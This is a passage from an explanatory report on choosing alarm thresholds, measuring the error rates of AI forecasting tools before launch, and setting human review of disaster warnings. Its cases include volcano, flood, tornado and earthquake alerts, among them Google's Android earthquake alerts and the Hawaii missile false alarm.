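The 2020 version of the Whakaari eruption forecast raised an alarm at a probability of 8.5%, according to the Rotorua Daily Post, which lists refining this number among the project's challenges. Under the cost-loss rule, this threshold is right if closing the island does 8.5% as much harm as it would prevent in an eruption. If an eruption would kill 22 people, the closure would have to be as bad as nearly two deaths. But eruptions at Whakaari have often come at night or when few people were there. If visitors are on the island a tenth of the time, the average eruption kills 2.2, and the closure would only have to be as bad as about 0.19 deaths. Tour operators and bereaved families would probably disagree about whether a short closure is that bad. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, closing during the ski season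 would cost far more, so the same probability might not justify it.

Some volcanoes give clearer signals. Origo's *Már órákkal a kitörés előtt jelezhetnek a vulkánok* (2026) describes a method at Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, that detects tiny ground movements as magma forces its way through rock. The method triggers an automatic alarm when the signal crosses a set level. It forecast 92% of eruptions between 2014 and 2023, from a few minutes to eight hours ahead, and about 14% of its alarms led to no eruption. The researchers don't regard those alarms as errors, because magma had moved and then stopped below the surface. A scientist can reasonably count them as successes, but under the cost-loss rule they are false alarms, since a hotel that emptied its rooms has paid *C* and no eruption came.

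### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Fifteen days of needless closure each year are acceptable only if people still obey the next warning. *The Problem of False Alarms* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a critic named Smith, who argued after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, that constant sirens had trained residents not to act. Smith complained partly that sirens sounded across a whole county when the warning covered only a small part of it, or when the danger was hail or wind. An agency could fix that by warning smaller areas, without changing its threshold.

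In a 2009 study, the economists Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as the tornadoes' intensity and the length of advance warning. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. In a region where tornadoes would otherwise kill 10 people in a decade, that means one to three more deaths. An agency would have to weigh those deaths against the lives it saved by warning of more storms.

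This is serious evidence, because warning services aim to prevent deaths. But the study doesn't show what people did when the siren sounded. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to see on radar, or more people in weak houses. A regression can adjust for such differences only if the researchers have measured them.

If false alarms do their damage by eroding trust, people should have some idea of how many they get, but they seem to have very little. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys in 2016 with about 4,000 adults in twelve south-eastern states and matched the answers to five years of warning records for each person's county. On average, 87% to 88% of the tornado warnings in those counties had been false. In one pair of surveys, people's average estimate was 39%. The correlation between what people believed and the real ratio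 was close to zero.

Neither the real ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action after a warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what Smith would expect. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely are more willing to shelter and more aware of false alarms.

The finding of no effect is less certain than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures for the second pair of surveys suggests that the odds of acting in a county where every warning was a false alarm could be anywhere from half to more than three times the odds in a county with no false alarms. Few of the counties had low false alarm ratios, and the surveys relied on people's memories of what they had done.

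An earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015) had a different result. It covered 804 people in US counties that had experienced tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. According to Lim and colleagues, it also found that the actual false alarm ratio didn't predict what people believed, but people in counties with a higher ratio were less likely to take protective action. It is odd that a ratio people can't perceive would change what they do. They may be reacting to a few alarms they remember well, or the ratio may be correlated with something else about those places. The survey left out residents of mobile homes, who are at greater risk and who gave about a quarter of the answers in the 2016 surveys.

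Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that false alarms lowered trust in the US weather service and people's intention to respond to future tornado warnings. Missed tornadoes also lowered both, so an agency can't protect its reputation just by issuing fewer warnings. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), however, found in research on winter weather that lowering the false alarm ratio didn't significantly improve compliance.

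People in the 2016 surveys also gave mixed answers when asked how false alarms affect them. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. More than half said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Relief and gratitude rose sharply when a warning proved false, while anger hardly changed.

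The studies don't support the belief that people stop responding after a certain number of false alarms, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The lives-only example shows that losing one percentage point of compliance per false alarm can raise a threshold fivefold. None of the studies measures this loss directly, so an agency should calculate its threshold twice, once assuming that false alarms don't affect later compliance and once assuming a plausible effect, and see whether its decision changes. Evidence from tornado warnings, where people usually shelter at home for a short time, may not carry over to evacuations that cost a family two days' pay.

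US tornado forecasters have moved towards fewer alarms. Since 2012 their false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have their detection rate and the length of notice they give. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one expert attributes this to a higher threshold for warnings, not a change in skill. Simmons defends the change there, citing his work with Sutter. If he is right, people respond better to the remaining warnings, but if that effect is small, they have lost warnings for little benefit.

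### Several levels of alarm

Different actions have different costs, so one town can reasonably have several thresholds. A graded alert assigns an action to each level. The table gives invented figures for the river town, with losses that include a money value for lives. Each row counts only the cost that step adds and the further loss it prevents after the earlier steps. Otherwise the benefit of evacuation would include protecting people whom the town had already moved.

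| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented if the flood comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the duty officer, who checks the river gauge | €200 | €40,000 | 0.5% |
| Open the school gym and move care-home residents | €6,000 | €120,000 | 5% |
| Sound the siren and evacuate the lower streets | €160,000 | €400,000 | 40% |

With these levels, the town would have woken the officer and moved the care-home residents at the 34% forecast, while keeping its 40% threshold for the siren. The officer could then have watched the gauge and ordered the evacuation if the river kept rising. The early steps disrupt so few people that the town can tolerate many false alarms at that level, and most residents would never hear about them.

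Alert levels help only if they lead to different actions. New Zealand's volcano scale describes a volcano's current activity and does not forecast eruptions. Whakaari had been at level 2 for 24 days when it erupted, and people were still visiting the island. Level 2 is the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting, so the scale could not show a further rise in danger. A level that barred visitors above a stated probability of eruption would have forced someone to decide whether to keep the island open.

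Sending low-level alerts to the public may reduce some of its trust in the highest level. In one study that Lim and colleagues cite, residents of the southern United States counted a watch, the lower level of tornado alert, as a false alarm if no tornado appeared. An agency can avoid this loss of trust by sending the lowest levels only to staff, hospitals and others who have to act on them.

Every extra level also gives people more to learn. The Jakarta Post's *lessons from volcano warnings in predicting the next pandemic* (2022) calls standardised alert systems vital for getting information across communities, but very hard to achieve because hazards, cultures and politics differ. Volcanic ash warnings for aircraft are an exception. When an event develops within minutes, the town may go from the lowest level to the highest before anyone has acted, so the threshold for the highest level still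 has to be right.

### Who may set the threshold

Choosing an alarm threshold divides harm between groups of people. At Ruapehu, a higher threshold would mean fewer closures for ski businesses but more danger for skiers. Scientists can estimate how many eruptions each threshold would miss and how many needless closures it would cause, but their expertise doesn't equip them to decide how many lost ski days are worth accepting to prevent one death.

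The public authority that would order an evacuation could choose the alarm threshold, because it answers both to the people a missed disaster would endanger and to those a false alarm would disrupt. Scientists would give it a short list of options, such as a threshold that misses one flood in ten with six false alarms a year and another that misses three in ten with one false alarm a year. Ardid and colleagues hope instead that their method will let monitoring agencies select thresholds that maximise the benefit to society. Those agencies understand the forecasts best, and in a sudden crisis nobody else may be able to interpret them quickly enough, but the threshold can be chosen months in advance.

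The people the errors would hurt should see the same list. They often know of harms that officials don't, for example that livestock left for a night will be lost, or that a shift worker who misses work may lose her job. Compensation can also change the choice. If the state pays for closed days, tour operators have less reason to press for a higher threshold, although taxpayers then bear the cost.

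An official who will be blamed for a missed flood but doesn't pay for evacuations has a reason to set the alarm threshold too low. If evacuations come out of the official's own budget, there is a reason to set it too high. Suppliers are in a worse position to choose the threshold, because they don't bear the consequences of either a missed flood or a needless evacuation. A contract should give the agency access to the system's underlying probability or score and the right to change the threshold.

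When a system makes predictions about individuals, harm is often divided more unevenly. An aid agency that uses a fraud-detection tool saves money when the tool catches a dishonest claim, but an honest family goes without food when the tool wrongly flags theirs. If the agency sets the threshold alone, it has little reason to count the family's loss in full. The same is true of an asylum authority, which doesn't suffer the consequences of refoulement.

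The accountable owner of the system should keep a written record of the threshold, the time window, the costs and losses used to set the threshold, and the name of whoever approved it. If the town had written down that a missed flood was only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, someone would probably have objected before the flood. After a model update, a score of 0.85 may no longer mean a 5% chance, so the agency has to work out the threshold again and update the record.

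## Measuring the error rate before launch

An agency needs to know how often a tool is wrong before it can set a sensible threshold or tell whether the tool beats the alternative. Fatal errors are the hardest to count because the events that lead to them are rare.

### What an average hides

Developers usually compare weather models by their average error over the whole globe. Tropical cyclones take up about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), so a model could do badly on every cyclone and still have an excellent average. In the paper's tests on storms from 2021 to 2023, two AI models had almost the same global score, but one of them, GenCast, scored 3% to 5% better around the cyclones. Yet for roughly the first six days of a forecast, GenCast underestimated the strongest winds by more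 than the other model did. Even the score for cyclone regions alone didn't show this weakness, which matters to anyone in the storm's path.

The usual measure of average error also favours cautious forecasts. It penalises a model that predicts no storm only once, but it penalises a model that predicts the storm at the right strength and the wrong hour twice, for missing the storm when it came and for forecasting it when it didn't. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, give this as one reason to test models directly on dangerous events, with measures suited to each hazard.

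### How many events a test needs

If a flood tool catches all 20 floods in a test, we can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is no higher than about 14%. A tool that misses 14% of floods has an 86% chance of catching each one, so it would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20).

After *n* events without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A single miss raises the bound by more than half:

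| Events in the test | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A river that floods once in ten years would take 30,000 years to produce 3,000 floods, but ten years of its records contain more than 3,600 quiet days. A supplier can therefore estimate the false alarm rate fairly precisely while knowing almost nothing about how often its system misses a flood. Buyers should ask how many cases each error rate is based on.

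The formula also holds only if the events are independent, and disasters often aren't. Two towns flooded by the same storm are closer to one test than to two. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested forecasts of heat far above local records and found only 28 cases in 2022, each covering one square of the map at one time. They warn that neighbouring cases may belong to the same weather event. If a model caught all 28, its miss rate could still be up to 10% if the cases were independent, or up to 63% if they came from three heatwaves.

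### The test, step by step

The test starts with data that the developers have not used to train the model, choose between versions or set the threshold. They should hold back whole years and whole river basins, because consecutive days of one flood resemble each other, and so do readings from neighbouring gauges. Extreme Weather Bench, a public set of test cases, draws on 2020 to 2024 because developers of global AI models often leave those years out of training. Some recent models were trained on them, so a buyer has to ask which years the developers used. For asylum summaries, the equivalent is a set of later interviews from an office and with interpreters that the developers have not encountered.

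Next, the agency tests the tool on the most extreme cases it can find, along with days that almost qualified. If the test includes only real disasters, a model that predicts disaster every day will score well, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. McGovern and colleagues therefore add marginal events for heatwaves, freezes and severe storms. They also check forecasts against ground stations where they can. The usual alternative is a reanalysis, which uses a model to reconstruct past weather from observations and has errors of its own. A test of asylum summaries should include transcripts where the decisive fact comes late or in passing, as the militia commander's visits did, and transcripts with no such fact, to check whether the tool invents one.

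The agency then reports the errors separately for each region, language and group that the system will serve. If a summary tool preserves the decisive fact in all 300 test interviews, the upper bound on its error rate is 1% for the whole set. But if only 20 of those interviews were in Sorani Kurdish, the bound for Kurdish speakers is 14%, and lowering it to 1% would take 300 interviews in their language. The benefit of AI weather models can also vary widely by region. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) measured how far two AI models improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in predicting whether a heat record would fall within three days. In Asia, the better model, Google's WeatherNext 2, cut the error in the forecast probabilities by almost a third. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, it cut the error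 by 9% to 12%, and the other model cut it by 1% to 2%.

Once the tool has passed its tests on old data, it runs silently beside the existing service. It receives live data, and the agency records each output and when it arrived, but nobody acts on the outputs. This exposes faults that tests on an archive can't, such as a gauge that stops transmitting in the storm or a forecast that arrives after the decision. Live use of this kind revealed the Whakaari eruption forecasting model's trouble with distant earthquakes. One rainy season may bring no serious flood, though, so the agency learns more from this step about false alarms and delays than about missed disasters. The duty forecasters shouldn't see the outputs, or their own forecasts will change and spoil the comparison. In case the tool predicts a catastrophe that the forecasters don't, the agency should name someone in advance who may show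 them the output, and record each time this happens.

Finally, the agency compares the tool with the existing service on the same events. Suppose that, of 40 floods, both caught 28, both missed 4, the tool alone caught 7 and the forecasters alone caught 1. Only the 8 floods on which they differed help to show which is better. If the two were equally good, the tool would catch at least 7 of those 8 only 3.5% of the time, so the tool is probably better. A split of 5 to 3 would be very weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the tool 36% of the time. Forty floods can be enough for this comparison, but they are far too few to establish a miss rate of 1%. The agency also has to compare false alarms and length of notice, because a tool can catch more floods just by warning more often.

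### AI and physics-based models on record weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) started the current debate about whether AI can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data with *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), covers about 249,000 local records of heat, cold and wind in 2020, and a further test on 2018. Most of the AI models had smaller errors over all weather than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, but HRES did better on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models underestimated the records, and the error grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models need more verification before anyone relies on them alone for early warnings.

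All the AI models in that study give a single forecast, which their training pulls towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34, 36 or 41 degrees, the average is 37. A model that forecasts 37 will miss a day that breaks a record of 40, even if it has correctly learned that this has a one-in-three chance of happening. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) examined the same three families of AI model. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, it found that AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES forecasts, once the researchers had recalibrated them all in the same way.

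The choice of score can reverse the ranking too. Biegert and colleagues found that the physics model generally does better on a score that covers only record-breaking days, while AI models mostly do better at longer range on a score that also counts false alarms. But the second score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. For a town with the flood barriers described earlier, a miss is 24 times worse than a false alarm, so a ranking based on this score would be a poor guide. The same study found that the AI models missed 90% to 96% of wind records, while the physics model missed 62%.

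Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different scenarios for the same day. Wessel and colleagues checked how often a heat record in 2022 was hotter than every scenario in an ensemble. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but for only 9% to 17% with WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the ECMWF figure to 9% to 16%, so a weather service could make much of this gain without AI. The AI models still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble. At individual weather stations, though, about half of the records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the uncorrected physics ensemble.

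Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found them generally better than ECMWF's physics ensemble on record heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. A warning agency should look beyond the overall scores, because they can hide larger errors when the extreme weather occurs. For the most extreme heat, two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics ensemble overall, but its error was 18% larger in the 28 cases where that heat occurred. The improvement came from giving less probability to extreme heat that never arrived, which the physics ensemble had predicted about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't help people when a heatwave does come.

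It isn't even certain which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard datasets of the weather in 2022. One contains about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, and only 317,000 appear in both. Some of the rankings change with the dataset, so an agency has good reason to use its own thermometers and gauges.

AI models are clearly better at forecasting a cyclone's position. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN still tended to underestimate peak wind. An agency might reasonably use FGN to decide which stretch of coast to warn, and the physics-based ensemble to estimate the storm's strength.

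Zhang and colleagues' result probably holds for the models they tested, but the newer studies make it hard to defend as a general claim about AI. Most of the evidence in AI's favour concerns temperature in a single year, so a service that issues heat alerts has good reason to start a silent trial of an AI ensemble, but a service that warns of windstorms has much less reason to do so.

### Floods where gauges are scarce

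Google supplies AI river forecasts in more than 80 countries, many of which have few gauges. The developers reported in 2024 that the model was reliable for extreme floods. They counted a flood as a hit if the forecast and the real river each rose above its own flood level within two days of the other. They set the forecast's flood level from the model's past output and the river's from gauge readings.

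In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reran the test using the gauge's flood level for both predictions and observations, and required the flood to come on the predicted day. The model then caught fewer than 6% of ten-year floods, and 93% of its alarms at that level were false. It did no better on 100-year floods, where 99% of the alarms were false. Only about 260 of the 5,065 river basins had a 100-year flood on record, so the researchers pooled these floods across basins.

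These results are alarming, but the test is strict. It covers only the model's estimate for the current day, with no advance notice. If the model predicts a flood on Tuesday and the water comes on Wednesday, the test counts a false alarm and a miss, although a family that left on Tuesday would be safe. A flood that comes a day before the predicted date is far worse, so a test of warnings should treat the two errors differently. Using separate flood levels can also be fair if a model consistently estimates too low and the agency corrects for it. The model's usefulness therefore probably lies between the results of the two tests. GloFAS, the global physics-based system that Google used for comparison, also scored much lower in the re-test, so the results don't justify preferring it. Li and colleagues add that beating one global system doesn't show that Google's model would beat a country's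 own forecasters. Google has since released a newer version of the model.

On a river without a gauge, nobody can count the floods a model misses. Developers can simulate this by leaving a basin's gauge out of the training data and testing the model there. Li and colleagues argue that a model which fails on rivers with gauges cannot be expected to work on rivers without them. That seems right, but success on rivers with gauges is limited evidence of success elsewhere, because those rivers may be larger or better mapped. Google's newer flash-flood forecasts, which cover 150 countries, get around the lack of gauges by using AI to process news reports (Wittenberg, 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*). If developers also check these forecasts against news reports, they will overlook floods that no newspaper covered, and a district without reporters will seem to have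 few misses.

Local testing is becoming easier. According to Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience*, the company has published the code of its river model so that national services can refine it with their own data while keeping control of that data. A service with even a dozen gauges that Google has never used could refine the model with some of them and test it on the rest.

### WMO's position

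WMO says rigorous verification is essential before anyone uses AI products operationally. Its expert bodies are developing ways to compare AI, physics-based and hybrid systems on forecast skill, physical consistency, robustness, and performance across regions and types of event. Its Secretary-General, Celeste Saulo, said in *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026) that AI should strengthen national weather services, not replace them.

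WMO sets no pass mark, so each national service must decide for itself how many floods a tool may miss. It can copy the method used in the pilots. In Malawi, forecasters run a Norwegian AI model locally, compare it with their existing forecasts and assess whether it is useful for warnings. WMO has also piloted AI river forecasting with Google and the weather services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. A separate WMO study of global flood products is meant to suggest common ways to verify them, which would make it harder for a supplier to choose a test that favours its own product.

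### What error rate is acceptable

The same miss rate can cause very different amounts of harm. If a warning system misses 1% of serious floods, a town that has one every ten years would go without a warning once in a thousand years, on average. If an asylum authority summarised 25,000 interviews a year, each with one decisive fact, the same rate would lose that fact in 250 of them. An agency should multiply the rate by the number of cases and the harm per error before deciding whether the rate is low.

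Humanitarian mine clearance once used an explicit figure of 99.6%. If this was the share of mines that deminers had to find, they could leave 4 in every 1,000. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, a team would have to find about 750 buried test mines without missing one. The figure is historical and would need checking against current rules before anyone cites it as a standard. US targets for tornado warnings allow forecasters to miss 28% of tornadoes, 70 times the share allowed for mines.

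Part of this difference reflects what is achievable, since deminers can search the same ground again, while a forecaster has one chance to predict a storm. How people act when they hear no warning also matters. A farmer walks onto a field because someone has declared it clear, but few people go down to the river because no siren has sounded. The limit should be stricter where people treat silence as proof of safety. This includes caseworkers who read only the summary, because they will assume that any risk it doesn't mention isn't there.

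An agency should apply its limit to the upper bound, not to the rate observed in the test. If a tool may miss at most 10% of floods, it passes by catching 29 out of 29, 45 out of 46, or 59 out of 61. Short tests are cheap but often reject good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would fail the 29-flood test 77% of the time and the 61-flood test 59% of the time. The agency should fix the number of floods beforehand, because a supplier who can keep adding floods until the result looks good will pass too easily.

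### When there are too few events

An asylum authority can build a large test more easily than a flood agency, which will never collect 3,000 major floods from its own rivers. Staff could mark the decisive facts in 3,000 old transcripts, or write a threat into transcripts that contain none, and count how many appear in the software's summaries. The software may recognise invented threats more easily than real ones mentioned by a frightened person, so the test should include both. Two people should mark each transcript independently, since one reader may overlook the same sentence as the software.

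For floods and eruptions, an agency can pool events from many places, as Li and colleagues did with river basins and the Whakaari team did with volcanoes. Pooling helps only if the places behave alike. The agency can also check how the error rate changes with the size of the event. If a tool misses 5% of two-year floods, 15% of five-year floods and 35% of ten-year floods, nobody should expect it to catch a fifty-year flood.

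Researchers can also test whether a model can forecast kinds of events that it wasn't trained on. Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking what it predicts. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe research university where Zhang works, proposes adding simulated extremes to the training data, which can partly fill the gap in real examples. Developers who do this should use a different simulator for the test, or the model may pass because it has learned patterns specific to the first one.

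The agency can bring these results together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the river town, the agency might record that the tool caught 38 of 41 moderate floods on similar rivers, that it did better than the forecasters on the same floods, and that it has never been tested in a fifty-year flood. That evidence is enough to let the tool wake the duty officer, but not enough to stop a forecaster from issuing a warning when the tool hasn't raised an alarm.

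The town should also keep a physics-based forecast running and have the officer check the river when either system signals a flood. A second AI model would probably add less protection, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to make errors on the same events. Each flood after launch adds to the count, and the town can give the tool more authority if the upper bound on its miss rate falls.

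## Fitting human review to the time available

Suppose a model detects a flash flood 25 minutes before it reaches a campsite, and the campers need 20 minutes to walk to high ground. If a duty officer spends 10 minutes checking the alarm before sending it, the campers will still be five minutes from high ground when the flood arrives. A review this long makes the warning too late even if the officer confirms every real flood.

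The time available for review is the warning time minus the time people need to receive the message and act on it. Here that is less than 5 minutes, so the warning should go out unless someone stops it. The officer might have two minutes to veto it and then keep checking after it has gone out. If she finds a faulty gauge at minute 10, she cancels the warning and the campers turn round halfway up the hill.

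Suppose 3 of every 10 alarms are real and a ten-minute check exposes 5 of the 7 false ones. If an officer checks each alarm before the warning goes out, the campers avoid five needless walks but have too little time to reach high ground in any of the three floods. If the warning goes out first, they reach high ground in all three floods but start five walks that are called off partway. Issuing first also means the warning goes out even if the officer is asleep.

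This default is right only where silence is the greater danger. An output that would itself do the harm, such as a decision to refuse protection or stop a family's aid, should never take effect just because a reviewer ran out of time.

| Time left before harm | Examples | What people do | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Earthquake shaking | Approve the rule beforehand | The alert goes out |
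| Minutes | Tsunami, tornado, flash flood | Hold a veto during a short window | The warning goes out |
| Hours | River flood, eruption | Decide each case by a fixed deadline | The warning goes out at the deadline |
| Days to months | Anticipatory action | Approve the trigger and the spending beforehand | The money goes out |
| Days to months | Displacement and food-crisis forecasts | Decide each case on a set date | A small, pre-agreed first step goes ahead |

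### Seconds: earthquake alerts

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, and S-waves, which travel at about half the speed and cause the strong shaking. A warning system detects the P-waves near the epicentre and sends an electronic alert that overtakes the S-waves. S-waves travel about 3 km a second, so a system that sends its first alert 6 seconds after the earthquake starts can't warn anyone within roughly 20 km. If a person took another 10 seconds to approve the alert, it would come too late for everyone within about 50 km, an area seven times as large that usually includes the places with the worst shaking.

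For earthquakes, people can therefore provide the oversight that ITU and its partners call for only by approving the rule in advance and reviewing the results afterwards.

The largest system of this kind is Google's Android Earthquake Alerts. Stogaitis (2025), an engineer on the system, explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that the motion sensor that rotates a phone's screen can also detect P-waves. When a phone that is lying still senses sudden shaking, it sends a signal and its rough location to a Google server. The server combines signals from many phones to confirm that an earthquake is happening and estimate its position and magnitude, then re-estimates both as more signals arrive.

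Hindustan Times' *Heads-up of seconds in Venezuela* describes two levels of alert, both of which require an estimated magnitude of at least 4.5. People expected to feel weak or light shaking get a "Be Aware" notification, which makes no sound on a silenced phone. People expected to feel moderate or stronger shaking get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and plays a loud sound whatever the phone's settings. Google says that 2.5 billion people now have access to some earthquake warning, up from 250 million in 2019, largely because of this system.

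Google's Android earthquake warning system has a very good published record on false alerts. The Google-funded study *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports that only three of the system's alerts were false. Thunderstorms set off two of them, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once set off the third. In February 2025 the system sent another false alarm to users in Brazil, and The Straits Times' *How some Venezuelans' Android smartphones warned of deadly quakes* reports that Google apologised.

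Misses are a much bigger problem. At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system sent 469 loud Take Action alerts. About half a million people got the quiet notification, which would not have woken them. Ten million people could have had the loud alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. The system sent 8,158 loud alerts for a second large earthquake that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

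Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithms. When they changed the algorithm and replayed the first earthquake, the system generated 10 million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. This shows they fixed the fault they had found, but rerunning the earthquake that exposed it is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next one. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system "performed well", and published the details more than two years later. Until then, governments relying on the alerts had no way of knowing that the algorithm had failed. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the US, worries that some countries might decide they don't need their own system because Google has one. Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems.

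Stogaitis reports that the typical error of the first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. A later earthquake suggests that an error of 0.25 is still too large for the loud alert. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026), by Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, examines a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025. The first quiet alert went out within about 6 seconds, and 90% of the people in the area of at least weak shaking lived where a phone could receive it in time. The median warning time was 56 seconds.

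The loud alerts almost completely failed. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but the loud alert covered only 1% of them, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had begun. Most of the others had already received the quiet alert. Mousavi and colleagues trace the failure to the final magnitude estimate, which stopped at 6.04 and made the alert area too small. If that is the whole explanation, a magnitude error of less than 0.2 left out nearly everyone the loud alert was meant for. The earthquake came at lunchtime, when people might notice a quiet notification, but most would have slept through one at four in the morning.

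The 90% figure is also a calculation from maps and population data. Of the 67,056 people who answered a survey attached to the alert, half said it reached them before the shaking, but most of those within 50 km of the epicentre said it came during or after. The respondents were self-selected and may have misjudged the timing, but a buyer should still want both the calculation and the survey results.

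Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system. On 24 June 2026 two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck within a minute of each other and killed more than 2,000 people. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026) reports that Google says its alerts reached 11.4 million people a few seconds to two minutes ahead. In Newsbeast's *Οι σεισμοί στη Βενεζουέλα και η αντίδραση της Google*, Stogaitis says that phones detected the first earthquake within 3 seconds, that alerts followed 6 seconds later, and that the alert area grew as the earthquake did. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) reports that one alert users shared online gave a magnitude of 6.2. That was probably an early estimate. It was at least 1.0 too low, but much closer than in Türkiye.

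The system seems to have done far better in Venezuela, though the evidence is limited. The 11.4 million figure includes everyone who received an alert, even people far from any danger. Harvard University, where one of the scientists behind the alerts works, estimates that they saved perhaps several hundred people, but that estimate would need support from hospital records or a survey of survivors. Knowing what share of people in the heavily shaken area had phones that sounded the loud alert before the shaking would settle most of the argument.

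False earthquake alerts also do some harm. Panic caused most of the injuries in Istanbul during the Marmara earthquake, where at least 359 people were hurt. But spending a few seconds under a table is a minor inconvenience for most people, so it is reasonable to let a system send alerts without human approval. An authority that allows this should itself approve the magnitude and shaking levels that trigger an alert, see the system tested on replays of past large earthquakes that the developers did not use for tuning, and require a public account within weeks of every serious miss. Google, rather than the countries whose people depend on its alerts, currently sets the trigger levels.

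### Minutes: a short veto and a fast cancellation

A tsunami from a nearby earthquake can arrive in half an hour or less. Japan's weather agency issued its first warning three minutes after the great earthquake of March 2011, but it initially estimated the magnitude at 7.9, and the true value was about 9.0. It forecast waves of 3 metres for the coast of Iwate and doubled the forecast 28 minutes after the earthquake, when some people had lost power or stopped listening. Since 2013, the agency has based its first warning on the largest earthquake it considers possible in the area if the size of a huge earthquake is uncertain. It calls the expected wave "huge" and gives the height later. People decided in advance how to handle the uncertainty, so nobody has to debate it in the few minutes before the first warning.

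The flash flood that killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, in the early hours of 4 July 2025 shows the danger of requiring approval before an alert is sent. The National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood warning at 1:14 a.m. According to dispatch recordings published by Texas broadcasters, a firefighter asked at 4:22 a.m. for an alert to residents' phones, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents reported getting the alert about an hour later, and others only after 10 a.m. United Nations University's *Catastrophic Texas flood* concludes that accurate forecasts don't protect people without local arrangements for passing them on. A rule that lets the dispatcher send the alert while still trying to reach the supervisor would be one such arrangement.

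People can also send the wrong alert. At 8:07 in the morning on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that a supervisor had started an unannounced exercise at a change of shift, using a recorded message that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer mistook the exercise for a real attack. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt, without needing a second person's approval.

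The confirmation step was useless because the worker who sent the alert was already sure. It gave him no new information, and its wording was the same for tests and live alerts. A better step would have required him to enter the source of the missile report, or a colleague to confirm the report with the military, which takes less than a minute when the line is already open. Afterwards, the state required two people for every alert and every test.

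The agency learned within about three minutes that there was no missile, but phones didn't receive the correction until 38 minutes after the alert. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert in the software, which stopped it from going to more phones but didn't notify people who had already received it. Staff had no correction ready, and they spent time finding out whether they were allowed to send one through the same system. Meanwhile, families sheltered in bathtubs and storm drains. A missile from North Korea would have landed within about 20 minutes.

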